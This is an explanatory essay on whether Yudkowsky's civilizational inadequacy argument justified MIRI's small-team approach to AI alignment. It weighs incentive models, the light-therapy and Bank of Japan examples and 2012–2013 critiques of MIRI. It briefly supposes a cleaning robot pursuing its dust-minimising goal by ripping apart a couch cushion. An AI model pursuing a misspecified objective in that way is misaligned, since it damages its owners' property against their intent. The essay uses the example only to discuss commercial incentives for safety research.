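# The civilizational inadequacy argument applied to AI safety research

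## What the argument claims and what has to be true for it to work

Proponents of the civilizational inadequacy argument hold that science, industry and government leave some valuable, feasible work undone for predictable reasons, and that a small group to which those reasons don't apply can therefore make more progress on it than established institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, set out the general theory in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Although the book is not about AI, MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* ranks it among the institute's most important nontechnical publications because it explains how MIRI judges projects and research programmes.

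MIRI applied this reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the modern field back to Yudkowsky's work. The hard part is aligning the more capable systems. The forum essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) explains that current techniques depend on human supervision, which people will not be able to provide reliably once the models surpass them.

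Complaints that nobody was working on AI alignment predate Yudkowsky's book. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 strategy meeting, he said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said one of his reasons for starting technical research was that no one else would. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, Yudkowsky recalled that before 2015 plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on aligning it. He added that interest had grown a good deal since, so even if alignment was neglected in 2013, it may not have been ten years later.

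Written out for alignment, the argument runs as follows.

1. It matters greatly whether advanced AI systems do what people intend, and research can affect whether they will.
2. Universities, companies and governments leave much of that research undone, and their incentives explain why.
3. Part of the undone work is within reach of a few capable people.
4. A small group with its own money and its own standards of success escapes the incentives that hold the others back.

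Therefore such a group can expect to do better on alignment than everyone else.

A rival to the premise about incentives is that academics neglected alignment because there was nothing useful to do. Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own argument, asking whether academics would already have taken any results within reach. The same reasoning appears in an old joke about two economists, in which one sees a $20 bill on the pavement and the other says it can't be real because somebody would have picked it up. Whether that reasoning is good depends on how many people pass by and whether they get to keep the money, which for alignment means how many researchers looked for results and whether they would have been rewarded for finding them.

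### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

Economists call a price efficient when you cannot predict which way it will move on average, though it may still jump. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you could know all the odds and still have no reason to buy or sell. The price of a heavily traded share such as Microsoft's comes close to this over short periods. Funds pay physics PhDs large bonuses to find errors in the price, and the PhDs learn quickly whether they were right. Whoever finds an error makes money by trading on it, and the trading removes the error. But efficiency is relative to the observer, so a price can be efficient for an amateur and not for an insider with unpublished news.

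Houses are different, because nobody can sell a particular house short. (A short seller borrows an asset, sells it and buys it back later, making a profit if the price has dropped.) Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices only go up. Ten thousand fund managers know the buyers are wrong, but they can only stay away while the buyers bid against each other. The price is predictably too high, and the managers cannot profit from knowing it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, meaning that you cannot gain an unusual amount of some resource, in this case money, because many competent agents already compete for it. If a house were underpriced, however, any of those managers could buy it.

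Adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one thing into another, such as dollars into lives saved. A system is adequate at a task if it has already taken the obvious opportunities to do it that take few resources. Medicine would be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every well-known way to do that at that price were already in use. In the standard example of inadequacy, a fairly obvious therapy might help many patients but no researcher has ever tried it, so medicine is inadequate at turning research hours into cures for that illness. Yudkowsky suspected this was true of very bright lighting for winter depression.

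A system can be both inadequate and inexploitable. Researchers may compete so hard for grants and publications that no easy gains of either kind remain, while a cure that patients badly want goes unpursued because it would bring its discoverer neither. Yudkowsky calls an available gain that nobody has yet taken "free energy". Such a system has none left in grants or publications but may have a lot in cures. The lack of academic work on alignment before 2015 is therefore not strong evidence that nothing could be done, unless academics stood to gain from doing such work.

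### A field with two faults

Yudkowsky uses a deliberately simple model of academia to show how such neglect can last. In the model, a project goes ahead only if a researcher and a funder both take it on.

The researchers want citations. He calls them, as a body, "opportunistic" at two citations per working day, meaning that if anyone can clearly see a way to earn 80 citations with 40 days of work, somebody will do it. This rate is the threshold at which someone in the field will take an opportunity. Most researchers earn citations at a far lower rate, perhaps ten in a year.

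Suppose first that the funders are benevolent and will pay for any project that yields at least one year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) per $100. Projects that meet this standard and also bring researchers enough citations get done. A project that would yield 1,000 QALYs per dollar and hardly any citations does not, because no researcher wants it. But a single researcher who cares more about patients than about citations can ask for the money and get it. A second will take the next most neglected project, worth perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and the remaining opportunities shrink as more such researchers join.

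Now suppose that the funders want prestige. Yudkowsky measures it in microHawkings, millionths of the glory of an association with Stephen Hawking, and assumes that some funder will always support a project that offers 20 of them per dollar. Projects now get done if they bring in at least two citations per day and 20 microHawkings per dollar. Consider a project worth 100 QALYs per dollar that offers neither. An altruistic researcher who joins the field can't find anyone to fund it, and an altruistic funder who joins can't find anyone qualified to do it. Either newcomer could get the project done if only their own side of the field had the wrong incentives, but here the other side's incentives stop them.

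The model shows that lasting neglect is possible, but not that any real field works this way. Yudkowsky also concedes that nothing matches researchers to funders as smoothly as an exchange matches buyers to sellers, so some projects that would suit both sides will fall through anyway. But if the altruistic researcher and the altruistic funder find each other, they can do the project together and ignore the competition around them. MIRI claimed roughly this for itself. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, Yudkowsky describes telling sceptics that MIRI relied on individual donors and had organised itself to avoid the pressure to publish or perish. He acknowledged that, as a result, its researchers would no longer be competitive for places in the best journals.

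In 2013, people already disagreed about whether academia had one fault or several in how it dealt with alignment. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the strategy meeting, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that academics mainly lacked cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a topic by how much good it would do. He said there would be many good researchers if academics could be persuaded to work on the problem anyway. Yudkowsky thought that many different problems, in individuals and in academia, combined to leave almost nobody even attempting the research. In the model's terms, Karnofsky was describing fragile neglect and Yudkowsky durable neglect. If Karnofsky was right, a small group might still do well by starting early, but its lead would shrink as soon as somebody gave academics a reason to join in.

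### Three causes of inadequacy

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy under three headings, and each has a counterpart in complaints about AI safety.

His category of deciders who do not benefit covers cases where the person with the power to act would gain little by acting. A scientist who runs a large, careful replication of someone else's finding gets little credit for it, so few scientists run them. In AI, a company that pays for alignment research bears the full cost, while safer systems benefit everybody, including its competitors. Economists call such a thing a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. But companies do have commercial reasons to solve some alignment problems. The discussion under another forum essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, includes an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel of a cleaning robot whose only goal is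 to minimise dust, and which might rip a couch cushion apart to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want that robot at home, so its makers have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem before selling it. Underinvestment would probably be worst for faults that customers cannot see, or that appear only in systems more capable than their overseers.

The second heading is asymmetric information, where somebody knows what the decider needs to know but has no credible way to pass it on. Used-car buyers face this because sellers of good and bad cars alike say their car is good. An official or donor who hears warnings about AI also hears from hundreds of other people with urgent causes, and usually lacks the training to rank them. People also disagreed in 2013 about how much this held safety back. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist and now the head of the AI company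 Anthropic, thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

The third cause, and in Yudkowsky's view the most important, is a bad equilibrium, a stable situation that most participants would like to leave but none can improve by acting alone. For example, hiring committees pay attention to prestigious journals because the best papers appear there, and researchers send their best papers there because hiring committees pay attention. A young academic who moves into alignment alone gives up publications that count towards a job, even if everyone in the field would be content to move together. Some people say that AI companies are in a similar position, in which each might prefer a more careful pace but won't slow down unless the others do. In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*,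 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that contrarianism can make sense in such situations, where even experts who know that the critic is right cannot act on it.

All of these causes are easy to allege, and Yudkowsky warns that anyone who goes looking for inadequacy will find it whether or not it is there. He suggests asking what else an explanation would predict. For years, American hospitals gave some infants an intravenous food that damaged their livers. One cynical explanation is that parents do not care very much about newborns. If that were true, few parents would have gone to great trouble to get a better product, but some drove for hours every month to buy one from a hospital in Boston, at a time when selling it across state lines was illegal, so the explanation fails. The same check applies to alignment. If academics stayed away because the subject brought no grants or publications,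 they should have started working on it once it did.

### The free energy fallacy

Even if all this is true, a newcomer can't expect to win within a broken system merely by doing its official job better. Yudkowsky calls that expectation the free energy fallacy. His example is a system that is supposed to cook omelettes but cooks terrible ones. A talented newcomer who tries to take over by cooking better omelettes fails, because the people inside the system are already competing as hard as they can for something else. In research, journals fill their pages with papers from prestigious institutions, funders have a queue of safer applicants, and researchers have no spare hours to try a new method.

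The incentives that create the opening in AI safety are also likely to make it hard for the group that fills it to raise money, hire people and get a hearing. Even a group that has found a better approach to alignment cannot count on grants or journal space. It must either bring resources from outside or compete on the system's ordinary terms, which means taking on the ordinary incentives. The argument therefore needs more than the four premises above.

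### Six conditions

The following six conditions are a checklist for deciding whether the argument holds in a particular case. Yudkowsky gives no such list, and only some of the conditions come from his text.

1. The problem matters. For alignment this depends on how capable AI will become. *The Problem*, a later statement from MIRI, argues partly from hardware: transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, so AI that matches the smartest people at every mental task should greatly outdo them in speed.
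2. Something systematic causes its neglect. An absence of research does not show this, because sheer difficulty would produce the same absence. There has to be an identifiable incentive or obstacle, and preferably some further observation that it predicts.
3. A few people can make progress. Yudkowsky's own question is how much work a given degree of outperformance would take. He thinks that in a realistic lifetime a person will find between zero and two problems on which years of effort would substantially improve on what civilization knows. Picking the right side in a dispute between experts is far easier, as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race than to win it. Alignment research requires running the race.
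4. The group can tell progress from error. Stock traders get this from the market, often within days. People who study the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet may go for years without meeting a fact that could prove them wrong.
5. It can get the resources it needs, which means skilled people and money and, for work on large models, computing power.
6. Others will use its results. Somebody who builds AI systems has to hear of the work, believe it and accept whatever it costs to apply.

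The conditions on systematic neglect, on progress by a few people and on resources are Yudkowsky's, though he does not list them together. He takes the importance of a problem for granted in the book, and MIRI argues for it elsewhere. The condition on error is partly his. He urges individual readers to run experiments, place real bets and admit mistakes, and this report extends that advice into a requirement for a research group. The condition on use is an addition. When Yudkowsky describes what a person can achieve against an inadequate system, he mostly means for themselves, and he explicitly leaves out the problem of widespread adoption. That is reasonable for someone treating an illness in their own household, but a research group working on other people's AI systems has to face the problem of adoption.

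If each of the six conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 26%. In practice they are not independent, and their dependence can lower that chance, since whatever causes the neglect may also keep away money and users.

### What it means to outperform

"Doing better than everyone else" can mean that the group makes more progress per person, makes more progress in total, or changes the outcome. People often defend the claim in one sense and rely on it in another.

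The claim about progress per person is the easiest to believe. A dozen people who work only on alignment may well each make more progress on it than academics who touch on it while working on something else.

Leading in total progress is harder, because it also depends on how many people are on each side. Suppose each of the *n* members of the group produces *a* units of progress and each of *N* others produces *b*. The group is ahead only if *na* > *Nb*, or equivalently *a/b* > *N/n*. A group of twelve must therefore be more than 50/12, or about 4.2, times as productive per person to lead 50 others, and more than about 83 times as productive to lead 1,000.

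*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* and its comments discuss this calculation, expressing the factor as a discount on outside work. The essay compares researchers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good, with everyone else whose work bears on safety. If outside work loses 80% of its value because the people doing it had other aims, one insider is worth five outsiders. One commenter credited insiders with about 70% of all progress, weighted by value, and thought the true discount was much larger than 80%. Another could not say whether doing research without long-term risk in mind reduces its value by 10% or 98%, a range that allows nearly any answer for a group of twelve.

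| Discount on outside work | Productivity factor | 50 others count as | 1,000 others count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 45 people | 900 people |
| 80% | 5 | 10 people | 200 people |
| 98% | 50 | 1 person | 20 people |

At a discount of 80% the twelve beat 50 others by a small margin. Against 1,000 others they lose even at 98%.

The disagreement over the discount is about whether alignment needs focused attention. The commenter who gave the 70% figure thought it does, and that research by people with other aims will do little for the core problems. Another commenter expected progress on deep mathematical questions to come by luck, from academics who already have the right ideas, and progress on safe engineering to come from whoever builds the systems, just as the Wright brothers could not have said how to make a modern jet safe. The essay's author used headcounts because they were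 easy to get, agreed that weighting by value would be better, and asked for any usable measure of productivity on the real problem. Without such a measure, a claim to have made more total progress depends largely on the size of the discount.

Whether a group changes the outcome depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work. Twelve people could out-produce a thousand and still change nothing if the thousand would have reached the same results a year later and still in time. Even a fiftieth of the progress could change a great deal if it was a necessary part that nobody else was going to supply. For example, a system with the right goals can still fail in unfamiliar conditions, so success on one of those problems does not make up for neglect of the other. The people building AI systems also have to use the work. Yudkowsky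 said in 2013 that he had never had much hope of going to an arbitrary AI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe, because its builders would need to have worked with that concern from the start. If he was right, a lead in research affects the outcome only when it reaches the builders before they have settled on a design.

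## Light bulbs for winter depression and the Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky illustrates the general argument with two main examples, a home treatment for his wife's winter depression and his criticism of Japan's central bank. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* he admits to cherry-picking both, so they can't show how often he is right when he disagrees with experts. But each includes a factual claim that later evidence bears on.

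### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Seasonal affective disorder is a depression that returns every winter and lifts in summer. The standard treatment is to sit for half an hour each morning in front of a light box, a lamp that delivers 10,000 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface) at the eye from about 20 cm. By 2014 Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had tried a small light box for an hour a day without success, but sunshine on a trip to Chile had helped. Since sunshine had helped, Yudkowsky reasoned that the next thing to try was more light. He hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600.

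Yudkowsky began by searching the web for a trial of the treatment. He searched harder when his first terms failed, but found none. How far this should have lowered his confidence depends on how likely he was to find a trial if the treatment worked. Suppose he gave it a 50% chance of working, and suppose nobody writes up a treatment that fails. If he had a 95% chance of finding a report of a working treatment, finding none should have cut his confidence to about 5%. If he had only a 30% chance, it should have fallen to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but his reasoning resembled the second case. He didn't trust medicine to have tested the idea and made the results easy to find, so he treated the empty search as weak evidence against it.

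He then ordered the cheapest LED bulbs he could find from Hong Kong, suspecting that American prices were higher for no good reason. The bulbs were dim and their colour was poor, so he gave up that suspicion and bought the expensive ones. This should have raised his opinion of the American lighting market, but it was irrelevant to medicine.

When about 100 bulbs were up, he paid $6 for a used volume of papers on the disorder. Flipping through it, he found no experiment with light above 10,000 lux and none with all-day light as bright as his apartment, which measured roughly 2,000 lux. That should have made him somewhat more confident that nobody had tried his treatment. He still thought the odds were close to even that some researcher had tested it.

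Trying the treatment was the most informative check. Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015 and only partly in the winter of 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. You would expect this pattern if the light was responsible. But she knew which treatment she was getting, and people with this illness often improve without bright light. *BioClock*, a 2025 trial protocol, cites a study of 96 patients in which 61% of those given bright light had recovered after three weeks, as had 32% of those given dim light.

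Yudkowsky had also missed some research. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* describes how scientists at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm built brightly lit rooms for experiments on hormones, which others developed into a treatment. In the randomised trial *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of 24 people improved by at least half with light-room treatment, compared with none of 24 in the control group. Researchers had therefore thought of lighting the whole room, but the team that eventually tried it at home all day found no earlier attempt to do so.

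### The trial of whole-room light

That team was Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2021), in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. They randomly assigned patients to treatments in the winter of 2020–21. Of the 62 who started, 32 used a standard light box for 30 minutes a day, and 30 hung 40 to 70 LED bulbs in a room at home and spent at least six hours a day there. Patients rated their own symptoms on a standard depression scale, starting from an average of about 27 points. After four weeks, the light-box group had improved by 13.2 points and the whole-room group by 11.6. About a fifth of each group had recovered.

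The trial does not establish that whole-room light is better than a light box, or that the two are equivalent. The averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a 6-point advantage for the box, about half of the whole improvement, to a 3-point advantage for the bulbs. The researchers knew that the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference and ran no significance tests on the difference. In the journal version, Sandkühler and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the treatment "seems similarly effective as the standard of care". The lack of a placebo group also matters, because light therapy has only a modest average advantage over control treatments, about 0.37 standard deviations across the 19 trials that *A Comprehensive Overview of the Neural Mechanisms of Light Therapy* cites.

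The trial also didn't quite test stronger light. The bulbs gave off far more light than the boxes, but they hung much further away, so patients received an average of about 1,400 to 1,800 lux at the eye rather than 10,000. Over a whole day, this still came to about twice as much light as the box gave. Patients whose rooms were brighter than the median improved by 16.7 points, and those with dimmer rooms by 8.9. This fits Yudkowsky's idea, but the researchers had not assigned brightness at random, and patients measured it themselves with a phone app. There is also evidence that brightness isn't the only factor. *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light* (Meesters, Dekker and colleagues, 2011) found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as 10,000 lux of ordinary light.

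More importantly, Sandkühler and colleagues did not select patients like Brienne, whom light boxes had failed, and they excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months. Yudkowsky predicted that bright rooms would help often enough to be worth trying in severe cases where other treatment had failed, and said he would be moderately surprised if they worked reliably. His prediction could be right even if bright rooms and light boxes work equally well on average.

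Yudkowsky guessed that nobody had run this trial before because researchers expected little reward for finding new cures. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest instead that so much light was too expensive until LEDs improved. Their equipment cost about €350 per patient. If they are right, medicine had missed this opportunity for only a few years. The trial's origin fits both explanations. It came after LEDs had become cheap, but the researchers took the idea from Yudkowsky's book, and he helped them raise money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and one private donor paid for the trial, which in Yudkowsky's model of academia makes it a case of altruistic researchers finding altruistic funders.

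The opportunity may also have been smaller than he supposed. He imagined a sceptic who assumes that 7% of people have the disorder severely and that about 9 million Americans might benefit from brighter light. *Phototherapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (White, 2025) puts the share of Americans with the disorder at 0.5% to 2.4%. If light boxes fail half of them, as the sceptic assumes, roughly one to four million people might benefit from brighter light, which would make it less surprising that the opportunity went unnoticed.

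### Too little money in Japan

In early 2013 Yudkowsky wrote in a draft report that he would not use Japan to estimate how fast an advanced economy can grow, because its monetary policy was "utterly deranged". He thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. When money is scarce, people and companies spend less. This would do little harm if wages fell at once, but wages are slow to fall, so companies cut output and jobs. On this theory, Japan had idle workers and factories that more money would have put back to work. Yudkowsky estimated the loss at trillions of dollars. A friend who read the draft objected that Japan also had a shrinking and ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation.

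Yudkowsky took the theory from economists who wrote blogs, in particular Scott Sumner. He chose whom to follow by watching whose predictions came true and checking their arguments as best he could. He pointed out that the bank's governors received no bonus when the economy grew, so he saw no strong reason to expect them to get policy right.

People who saw the mistake also could not profit from it. Investors already knew the policy was bad and had priced it into Japanese shares, so betting against those shares would have brought no unusual gain. Trading could not correct the mistake either, because only the bank controlled the supply of yen. Even the government had pressed for looser policy, and the bank had refused.

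The policy changed under Shinzo Abe, who had put monetary policy in his election platform. The Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply, and share prices jumped when investors learned of the plan. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3% after trending downward, and he took this as confirmation of his view.

### What happened after 2013

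Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this account with official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a jump in April 2014 almost certainly caused by a rise in sales tax. In the forum thread *The Bank of Japan never carried out the policies that Eliezer favored*, a commenter put growth from 2013 to 2017 at about 2% a year before adjusting for inflation and 1% after, which implies that prices rose by about 1% a year.

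Economists who favoured the new policy had also expected more of it. Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, called the policy state of the art but said it had very limited success in raising inflation, contrary to conventional theory. He blamed economists' models, which greatly exaggerate how much people respond today to interest rates expected in the distant future.

To support his argument, Yudkowsky cites critics of the Bank of Japan, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. In Brookings' *Some reflections on Japanese monetary policy*, Bernanke recalled arguing that the bank could readily overcome its problems if it showed more resolve. He wrote that the bank had since shown great resolve, with generally positive results, but still had trouble reaching its target. The Japan Times (2019) reports that he conceded he had been far too certain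 and regretted the tone of some earlier comments. However, in The Japan Times' *Former Fed chief Bernanke endorses BOJ's inflation goal* (2017), he says there was still a strong case for pursuing 2% inflation.

Responding to Barnett's criticism, Sumner said the policy did raise output for a time, but "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive because creating money does not raise output in the long run. He noted that unemployment fell to very low levels. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, which should have reduced growth, so he argued that steady growth could hide a benefit from the policy. But adjusting for population also makes the earlier slump look milder. A reader of *Inadequacy and Modesty* calculated that Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far behind 2.0% in the United States.

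Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that his view never had a proper test, because the bank did not create enough money to produce the inflation he wanted. If so, the events of 2013 cannot confirm his view either. If tight money had been costing Japan trillions, even partial easing on this scale should have visibly raised growth. Most likely, he was right about which way policy should move and badly wrong about how much Japan would gain. Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money.

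### Knowing better, doing better at home and changing the system

Yudkowsky could be right about the Bank of Japan's monetary policy without making money from it or having any say in the bank's decisions. The policy changed because Abe won an election. Sumner, whose blog had persuaded Yudkowsky, did not claim much influence either. Writing for Econlib (2017), he called his success modest, said he had not convinced the profession, and described himself as one tiny part of the "wisdom of crowds".

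The light bulbs were a success at home. Yudkowsky could see whether Brienne felt better without a new theory of winter depression or anyone else's agreement. He thinks a person can do something like this about once a year by combining existing ideas and testing them for a few weeks.

At first, he did not also try to change how doctors treat the disorder. He assumed that whatever had kept researchers from trying brighter light would also keep them from following up on his anecdote. His book eventually led to a trial, which Italian psychiatrists have built on. In *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025) plan to compare the light box with a lamp that fills a room with parallel rays, as sunlight does. They still describe the light box as the standard treatment.

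An AI safety group cannot settle for success at home, since other people have to use its results. The two examples meet the six conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Light bulbs | Bank of Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The problem matters | Yes, for up to 2.4% of Americans | Yes, though probably not by trillions of dollars |
| Something systematic causes its neglect | Unclear: poor rewards for researchers or expensive lamps | Plausible: governors gain nothing from growth, and nobody else can act |
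| A few people can make progress | Yes, in one household | Yes in judging the policy, no in setting it |
| They can tell progress from error | Within a winter for one patient, but 62 patients were too few to compare the treatments | Poorly, because taxes and population changed too |
| They can get the resources | Yes: $600 at home, donations for the trial | Criticism cost little, but no outsider could buy control of the policy |
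| Others use the results | Hardly so far | Yes, after an election |

### How to stop a false story

Yudkowsky warns that stories of inadequacy are easy to invent. People who mock hedge fund managers can always find something foolish the managers have done, but this doesn't help them double their money in the stock market. He has believed such stories himself. After reading attacks on string theory, he suspected that modern physicists could not reliably predict a new kind of particle, and he bet $25 against the discovery of the Higgs boson. When physicists found it, he raised his opinion of their other predictions.

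The bet worked for the same reason as the order from Hong Kong. In both cases, his story about other people's incompetence implied a particular result, and he could not explain the result away when it went against him. The bulbs in Brienne's bedroom offered a similar test, since another bad winter would have counted against them.

He had no such safeguard for Japan. If he had looked up the official GDP series, he would not have written that output had been falling. To test the larger claim, he would have had to write down, before the policy changed, how much growth and inflation he expected over the next few years and how large a shortfall would change his mind. He would also have had to choose the right measure. Sumner's theory is mainly about total spending before adjustment for inflation, so one good year of real growth was weak evidence for it.

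## The Singularity Institute's plan for a small team, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky tried his light bulbs in one winter for $600. His plan for AI was much harder for a small group to carry out. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, would work out how to make an advanced AI safe, and perhaps build one, before anybody else built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky called this Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. The team could produce useful theory just by making progress, but to build the AI first it had to overtake every university and company in the field.

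### From early projects to a research programme

The institute was founded in 2000, but the plan came later. Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion under Hurford's *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013) that it took him years to accept that AI research could do harm. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, listed some of Yudkowsky's earlier efforts, including a programming language called Flare, some commercial software, and an attempt to create an AI, not specifically a Friendly one, before the nanotechnology wars Yudkowsky had once expected by 2015.

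Yudkowsky then spent several years writing essays on rationality, partly to recruit researchers. In 2011 a forum member pointed out that the essays had apparently not yet brought in a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Shulman replied that talented mathematicians and computer scientists were increasingly interested, but that the institute, which had nobody with a PhD on its staff, had no real core team for them to join.

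According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 strategy meeting, Yudkowsky said the institute would next bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, find the money to pay them, and hold research workshops. It would leave as much community building as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation that taught reasoning skills. Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled administration and organised the workshops, and Yudkowsky was about to write up a list of open problems. Paul Christiano, a young theorist, was developing a mathematical result from a November 2012 workshop. Muehlhauser had shifted the institute's focus from strategy to technical research only in early 2013, and he wrote that year that the institute was still years away from recruiting a team to build a Friendly AI.

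Private donors paid for all this. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the investor Peter Thiel were the best known of them.

### Why the team was to be small

Shulman had given one reason in 2011, which Wei Dai (2013) quotes in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. An institute could choose the members of a small team for their willingness to abandon a design they could not show was safe, however much work they had put into it. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". A company with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat would presumably find it much harder to abandon a design.

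In Hurford's thread, Yudkowsky also wrote that mainstream researchers were good at building large, straightforward things, but he expected them to fall into one of many fatal traps because they cared ten or a hundred times too little. He did not think a Friendly AI would be an enormous piece of engineering. If it needed a few deep ideas and great caution, a small team would not be at much of a disadvantage.

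A method that helps make AI safe may also help somebody build AI sooner, so Yudkowsky thought researchers should mostly not publish such information. Muehlhauser had in mind the sort of security that had mostly worked for the Manhattan Project, and noted that one rich donor could fund some versions of the team discreetly. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, replied that attackers have a large advantage over defenders in information security, and that a smaller team has fewer people to catch its mistakes. Both replies count against the plan, because a small secret group gives up most of the outside checking that other scientists rely on.

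Shulman also used the Manhattan Project, which had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates, as a measure of talent. AI in 2011 was attracting a much smaller share of the world's scientific talent than nuclear weapons had, so a small team could more easily become prominent in the field. He was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, the institute could assemble competent researchers, including people with PhDs from the best departments or mathematics contest results that only one person in 100,000 could match. He was less confident that it could assemble a large fraction of all the talent working on general AI, after adjusting for quality. That would take much better recruiting, and only a team of that strength could reasonably hope to finish first.

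### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long explanation of why he did not recommend giving money to the institute. He thought that an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily have made a mistake. He also questioned why anyone would have to build such an AI. He suggested that an advanced AI could instead be a tool, which he distinguished from an agent that acts by itself. A map service is a tool in this sense, because it shows the driver the best route and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky also thought that the institute's picture of the future depended on many specific assumptions all being true.

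He also criticised the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to believe they reasoned unusually well, though they had done little that would prove it to an outsider.

Yudkowsky answered the technical argument. He argued that a person can judge a driving route but might be unable to judge a plan from a system far more capable than any human, so human approval would not make the plan safe. Muehlhauser answered the criticism of the organisation, accepted much of it, and said the institute was improving. Neither reply presented the kind of achievement Karnofsky had asked for, and the same complaint was repeated the following year.

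### A medium probability of success

Peter Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, was a member of the effective altruism movement deciding where to donate. Yudkowsky and others had claimed that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success, and in 2013 Hurford asked what they based this on and what would count as success.

Yudkowsky replied in Hurford's thread that success meant building a Friendly AI, though he would not count his life wasted if others picked up MIRI's work after the institute had gone. His main evidence was that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work or to care enough to start. He compared the problem to a rope. One more person adds little when many are already pulling, but hardly anybody was pulling on this one. He also thought much of the work had to be done in sequence, so an early start would be worth more than a large staff later. He asked why anyone would doubt that workshops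 and paid researchers would make progress on the problem if it were an ordinary mathematical one.

A commenter called Furcas answered that he did not doubt MIRI's progress but doubted that it would succeed, because it was in a race against people working on an easier problem, and being 80% of the way there would be no use if those people finished first. Another commenter, roystgnr, pointed out that if nobody else is working on a problem, you can be confident that nobody will make your work redundant, but you learn nothing about whether you can solve it. The same limit applies to the civilizational inadequacy argument in general. Neglect raises the value of the first results in a field, but the chance of finishing depends on how hard the problem is and how much time is left.

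Yudkowsky asked how likely MIRI was to have been valuable if the future turned out well. Furcas guessed more than 10%, maybe 50%, which was the only large figure in this part of the debate. But Furcas also thought the future would probably turn out badly, so his estimate of MIRI's overall chances was low. Yudkowsky gave no number for MIRI's success, and Shulman noted that Yudkowsky had published many of his arguments but no detailed account of his estimates.

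Yudkowsky refused to argue that even a tiny chance of saving the world is worth funding. One reason to distrust that argument is that a large enough prize makes up for any probability, however small. A one-in-ten-billion chance of saving eight billion lives saves 0.8 lives on average, and including future generations makes the figure larger. A charity with no real prospects could justify itself in the same way. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky was objecting to chances like 0.0001% and would accept 10%, which people can still reason about. Without the argument from tiny chances, he needed some reason to believe that MIRI's chance was not tiny.

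He did not think anyone could calculate it. His approach, which he called "heroic epistemology", was to keep working on the hardest part of the problem, because doing so teaches you enough to use opportunities you could not have foreseen. He thought donors could compare the available plans and pick the most plausible without putting an absolute number on any of them. He added that any general rule that ruled out a Friendly AI would also have ruled out Google and Apple.

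Shulman replied that he needed no such rule. Google's founders committed fully only once they had an algorithm with obvious commercial value. An investor looking at Apple's founders early on might have given them a medium chance of doing well and a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of enormous success. Yudkowsky had also picked both companies after they had succeeded. Shulman was willing to expect great things of particular people. He had known Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook and, based on Zuckerberg's ability and record, would have put his expected wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He wanted similarly strong evidence for MIRI.

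### What would show that a dozen people could outrun the world

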